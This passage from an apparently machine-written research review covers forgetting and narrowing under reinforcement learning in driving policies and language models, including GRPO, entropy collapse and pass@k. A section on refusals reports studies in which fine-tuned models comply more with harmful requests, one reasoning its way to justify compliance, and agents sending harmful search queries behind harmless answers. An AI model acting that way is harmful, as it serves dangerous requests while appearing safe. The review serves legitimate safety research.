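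The best version weighted each scene by 1 minus the car's predicted chance of success. Like the weights for starting states and past opponents described earlier, this can bring back scenes that the car has begun to forget, provided its predicted chance of success in them falls. One of the predictor's inputs describes how the current policy behaves in 149 fixed probe states, similar to the fixed set of rare states suggested earlier for measuring churn. But the predictor was right only about 73% of the time, and the researchers trained it on earlier policies and then froze it, so it may miss new kinds of failure. The scene library also keeps at most five generated versions of each recorded scene and deletes the oldest first, so conflicts that the car once learned to handle can disappear from its training.

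A fixed set of dangerous scenes gradually loses its value in another way. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that the failures of an improving driver move into ever rarer situations. Its attacker therefore learns alongside the driver. The ideal attacker chooses another vehicle's path y with a probability proportional to

P(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

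P(y) is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, and J(y) is the return the current driver would earn against it. The smaller τ is, the more training concentrates on the worst cases and moves away from ordinary traffic. The driver's full return includes more than collisions, so the attacker can also find situations in which the car leaves the road.

More exposure to a hazard does not always teach a policy to handle it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car had to react to a hazard hidden from view. It kept failing even after extended training, and its gains in reward were temporary. Performance improved when an expert policy, trained on human demonstrations and corrections, took over whenever the car's own policy was unreliable. The car may never have learned the right response by itself.

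Another common training method compares several runs from the same scene and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for pre-trained driving models now works this way. If one run in 1,000 fails and each group has eight runs, 99.2% of groups contain no failure to compare with a success. The survey proposes concentrating feedback on key moments such as braking or a near-collision, which is similar to how Feng and colleagues select critical states.

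Self-play can produce far more driving than any fleet. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that drivers trained in a simulator called Gigaflow covered more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. The paper's own drivers did not reach that level. The Gigaflow figure is not comparable with the roughly 800,000 kilometres that American drivers average between crashes reported to the police. The simulated drivers met traffic produced by self-play, which may seldom create the situations that human drivers cause, just as the Go programs seldom created cyclic groups in self-play.

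### Checking ordinary driving

Reinforcement learning can also damage a driving model's general competence. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learned first by imitation and then by driving in a simulator. Two rounds of this online training gave the best results, and with more rounds the model's overall success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, which occurred because the policy fitted its recent experience too closely.

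A good final score is weaker evidence that a policy has kept its skills than a comparison of earlier and later versions of that policy. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that its driving policy completed 77% of the route in ordinary traffic, compared with 67% for a policy trained by an older adversarial method. Their collision rates were similar, at 16% and 18%. The paper says its training alleviates catastrophic forgetting, but these figures compare two finished policies, so they don't show whether either one lost skills during training.

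Mixing in ordinary data is a common precaution. *M4World* (2026) uses equal shares of rare and ordinary clips to teach a driving simulator to display unusual objects without drifting away from normal scenes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) fine-tunes a planner on 1,121 generated scenes mixed with a replay of its original training data. The fine-tuning is supervised, but the evaluation would suit reinforcement learning too. The study tests the planner on 616 critical scenes and on the 559 unedited scenes they were generated from, which it calls benign twins. In the twins, it measures how far the car travels and how often it brakes hard. A car that has learned to brake for every nearby vehicle would do well in the critical scenes but poorly in their twins.

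## Language models: what reinforcement learning narrows and what it keeps

The same framework applies to a language model. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, the model's earlier output and any results from tools. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The policy is the model, which gives a probability for every token. A rare state is a kind of prompt, or a turn in a long task, that training seldom contains. If a developer trains a model only on mathematics, requests for dangerous advice are rare states. Another example of a rare state is the point in a long programming task when a test shows that a much earlier step was wrong.

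Much of this training uses verifiable rewards: a program checks each response and gives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the same kind of group comparison as the driving models in the previous section. If the model writes K responses to a prompt, a response with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

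If all K responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, the group contains nothing to reinforce. The model therefore largely stops learning from a prompt once it has mastered it, even if the prompt stays in the training set.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. In one state it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) × log π(a|s)

The entropy H is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked the average entropy of 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters while training them on mathematics and code. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200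 of 2,400 updates.

Accuracy R followed entropy closely enough to fit a curve with two constants:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, the curve stops at b − a, so researchers can use early measurements to predict the level at which a run will stall.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for a softmax table under the natural policy gradient. With learning rate η, one update changes the entropy in state s by about

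−η × Cov(log π(a|s), A(s,a))

The covariance is positive when the actions the model already favours also score best. Reinforcing those actions concentrates the policy further, while reinforcing a rare action that turns out well raises entropy. In their measurements, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds that the narrowing compounds, because each update uses samples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a decline in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

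The narrowing also occurs on text outside the training set. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy measured on training prompts was a good predictor of entropy on unseen data such as test sets.

A policy with low entropy may have dropped only bad options, so researchers have to test what a model can still do to find out whether it has lost competence. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance varied greatly from task to task. It also found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less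 well.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

One such test, called pass@k, gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on two problems before and after training.

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
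|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The usual score has almost tripled, while the model has practically lost the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Training raised the success rate on many problems to nearly 100%, but it also increased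 the number that the model never solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The starting model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. To test whether low entropy explained the gap, the researchers made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k only a little.

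Here the starting model serves as the saved earlier version, and its success shows that the model lost some ability during training. The loss may not be complete, because by the 3/n rule from the driving tests, 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. The trade-off is good for most users, who see one answer, but less good for a developer who wants to continue training, because a solution that never appears in the samples cannot earn a reward.

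Later work partly supports this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but solved them all when the researchers sampled 64 responses per problem. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

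Other results suggest that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then reinforces what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families. The new solutions may have come from the teacher, with reinforcement learning making them reliable, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's solutions widens this range. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

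Longer training alone has had diminishing returns in at least one case. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) started from a small model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged 61.70% on six mathematics benchmarks. Another 1,875 steps of ordinary training raised the average to only 62.02%. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether the extra steps widened or narrowed the set of problems the model could solve.

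### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Despite this narrowing, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of other abilities than supervised fine-tuning on written answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while hardly changing the scores on these benchmarks, whereas every gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a loss elsewhere. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a large loss.

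They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from where it started. Most tasks have many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find ones near the original policy because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever its training examples contain.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient methods converge to the policy with a perfect score that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives A 75% and B 25%, with a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Imitating a teacher who always writes B also gives a perfect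 score, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

They tested the account on a small image network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence on the *digit* task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

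They also calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that distance from the original answers matters more than the algorithm. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from mistakes therefore does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less.

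The divergence predicts average forgetting on broad benchmarks, but it may not predict forgetting in one rare context. In the "go" and "stop" example from the beginning, raising w from 6 to 10 produces a divergence of only 0.007 in common state A but 0.43 in rare state B, about 60 times as large. A developer who measured the divergence only on the training task would see almost no change. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge, or establish whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

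### The penalty toward a reference model

Their reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers add one. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the objective as

maximise E[reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (usually the starting one), and β sets the strength of the penalty. For one prompt x, the divergence is

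average over responses y *that π writes* of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The penalty is computed on prompts and responses from current training, so it resembles kickstarting in the NetHack study. In contexts that training never reaches, both methods can protect behaviour only indirectly, through the shared weights. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies tests it.

The direction of the divergence also matters for rare behaviour within contexts that training does reach. Suppose the reference model checks its work 5% of the time, and training reduces this to one time in a million. The penalty is only about 0.05, because the formula weights each response by how often the new model writes it. If the two models were swapped, as in the kickstarting formula, the divergence would be about 0.49 and would keep growing as the behaviour became rarer.

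This may help explain why Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 was about the same with a penalty of β = 0.001 as without one, but pass@128 was much lower. The penalty therefore did not preserve the model's range. Cui and colleagues found that a penalty toward the reference model kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics or code weakens a model's refusals. They gave models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections before and after training, and a separate classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Averaged over six models, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points in two models.

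The averages combine very different starting points. The table pools the five collections by number of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
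| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The whole average improvement comes from a specialised mathematics model that answered most harmful requests before training. The other four reinforcement learning runs slightly increased harmful responses, including all three that began with a model tuned to follow instructions. Most of these increases are small enough to be chance. The clearest is for the 32-billion-parameter model on the largest collection, where harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, nearly four standard errors. In the last three rows, which share a starting model, reinforcement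 learning still does better by a wide margin. Reinforcement learning seems to do little damage to refusals, but the data do not rule out some damage.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each line of reasoning by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success. If success and safety are statistically independent, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. If they are not independent, Cho and colleagues bound the change by the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance. The bound is loose, because if training raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, the χ² divergence is 1 and the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points. The argument also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the best policy for it, so it leaves out interference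 between prompts.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) is consistent with the supervised results. After fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning, a smaller s1.1 model complied with harmful requests significantly more often. Its written reasoning sometimes included justifications for treating a request as acceptable. After these sentences, internal signals of perceived harm weakened and those of compliance strengthened. A model can therefore still recognise a request as harmful at the start of its reasoning and then answer it.

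Tests on single prompts cover only part of the problem, because an agent reaches many of its unusual states several steps into a task. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reaches the less favourable conclusion stated in its title. It rates refusals, final answers and search queries separately, each from 1 to 5. Separate scores are useful because an agent may send harmful queries and then give a harmless final answer.

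A model can fail to refuse harmful tasks because its setting gives it no proper opportunity to, even when training has not destroyed the skill. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they worked as agents without an explicit safety check and a way to refuse. With both added, they refused more than 90% of harmful tasks, and GPT-5 still completed 99% of harmless ones.

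There is even less evidence on error recovery. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) found that models tend to verify and correct their own work at points of high entropy. Training that lowers entropy might therefore make corrections rarer, but the correlation does not prove this. A direct test would insert the same mistake into a long task and compare how often the model detects it before and after training.

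### Mixing in safety prompts

Developers can make dangerous requests common in training and reward safe responses to them. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning for safety gave better safety and reasoning scores than supervised training on safety examples. The Qwen3-8B version scored 0.81 and 0.58 on two safety benchmarks and solved 96.4% of the 500 mathematics problems. The reward must not favour refusing everything. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a set-up in which a response earns a reward of 1 only if it is safe and meets a helpfulness condition that rules out needless refusals. The aim of that work is to teach a model to recover after its own reasoning has become unsafe, which is closer to error recovery than refusing at once.

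Under GRPO, added prompts mostly correct a loss of competence after it has begun. If the model fails on 1% of responses to a safety prompt, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a failure the model can learn from, compared with 57% at a failure rate of 10%. A model that always responds safely gets no signal from these prompts, so interference can weaken its safe behaviour until failures appear. Applying the reference penalty to the same prompts would resist this drift earlier, much as behavioural cloning on stored states did in NetHack. This combination has not yet been tested on rare contexts.

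### Keeping entropy up

Cui and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus worked poorly. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and a value in between kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. They also found that a few tokens caused most of the entropy collapse. The 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

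Their two methods act only on such tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few of them, chosen at random, out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to those with the highest covariance. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | With Clip-Cov | With KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| 32 billion | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

*Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for verl, the software that implements the methods, reports that entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high as under plain GRPO at the point where GRPO's entropy had levelled off.

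The protection can fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov saw its score on the 500 problems fall from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the score did not recover. The model's responses had grown to the length limit, and almost none contained a properly marked answer. Because nearly every response was wrong, GRPO had nothing to reinforce in most groups, and Clip-Cov had no effect on most updates. Another limitation is that higher entropy keeps alternatives available in general, without favouring the few that matter in a danger state.

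### Replaying solutions and returning to rare turns

DeepSearch stores successful solutions so that the model can learn from them again. During training, it builds a tree of partial solutions to each problem and expands the most promising branches, which can uncover correct answers that ordinary sampling misses. If the model still mostly fails on the problem afterwards, DeepSearch saves the correct solution and includes it with the model's new attempts the next time the problem comes up. This guarantees that the group contains at least one success for GRPO to reinforce.

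After 50 steps and 330 GPU hours, the model's average accuracy had risen from 61.70% to 62.95%. The longer run of ordinary training reached 62.02% after 1,883 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues did not test the replay separately, and their other experiments indicate that part of the gain came from the search and the scoring of intermediate steps.

Wu and colleagues describe the replay as a defence against catastrophic forgetting, but it covers only problems that the model has not yet mastered. After each phase, the method tests the remaining problems and keeps those with a success rate below 25%. With four attempts per problem, one success removes it. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 59% chance of being removed in a single test, and removed problems never return. If the model later loses the skill, neither the replay nor the filter will detect the loss. A retention rule designed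 to prevent forgetting would also keep some solved problems and retest them occasionally.

Developers can also start training in the middle of a rare situation, as KataGo's developers did with attack positions. This is easy with text because copying the conversation restores the model's whole input, although tools and files may need restoring too. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has the model continue from the opening parts of failed attempts at problems it has otherwise mastered, so it regularly practices continuing from mistakes it rarely makes.

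*MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns agents to rare turns without changing the model's weights. The agents play text-based games such as poker and negotiation, and 40% of games can start from a stored sequence of moves, with rarer sequences more likely to be chosen. The system writes lessons from the games into the agent's prompt and a separate memory. Across five games, this and the system's other components raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate from 25.1% to 49.5%. Since the weights stay fixed, practice in one situation cannot cause interference in another. Lessons can still be lost, because the system deletes both when a new one contradicts an old one.
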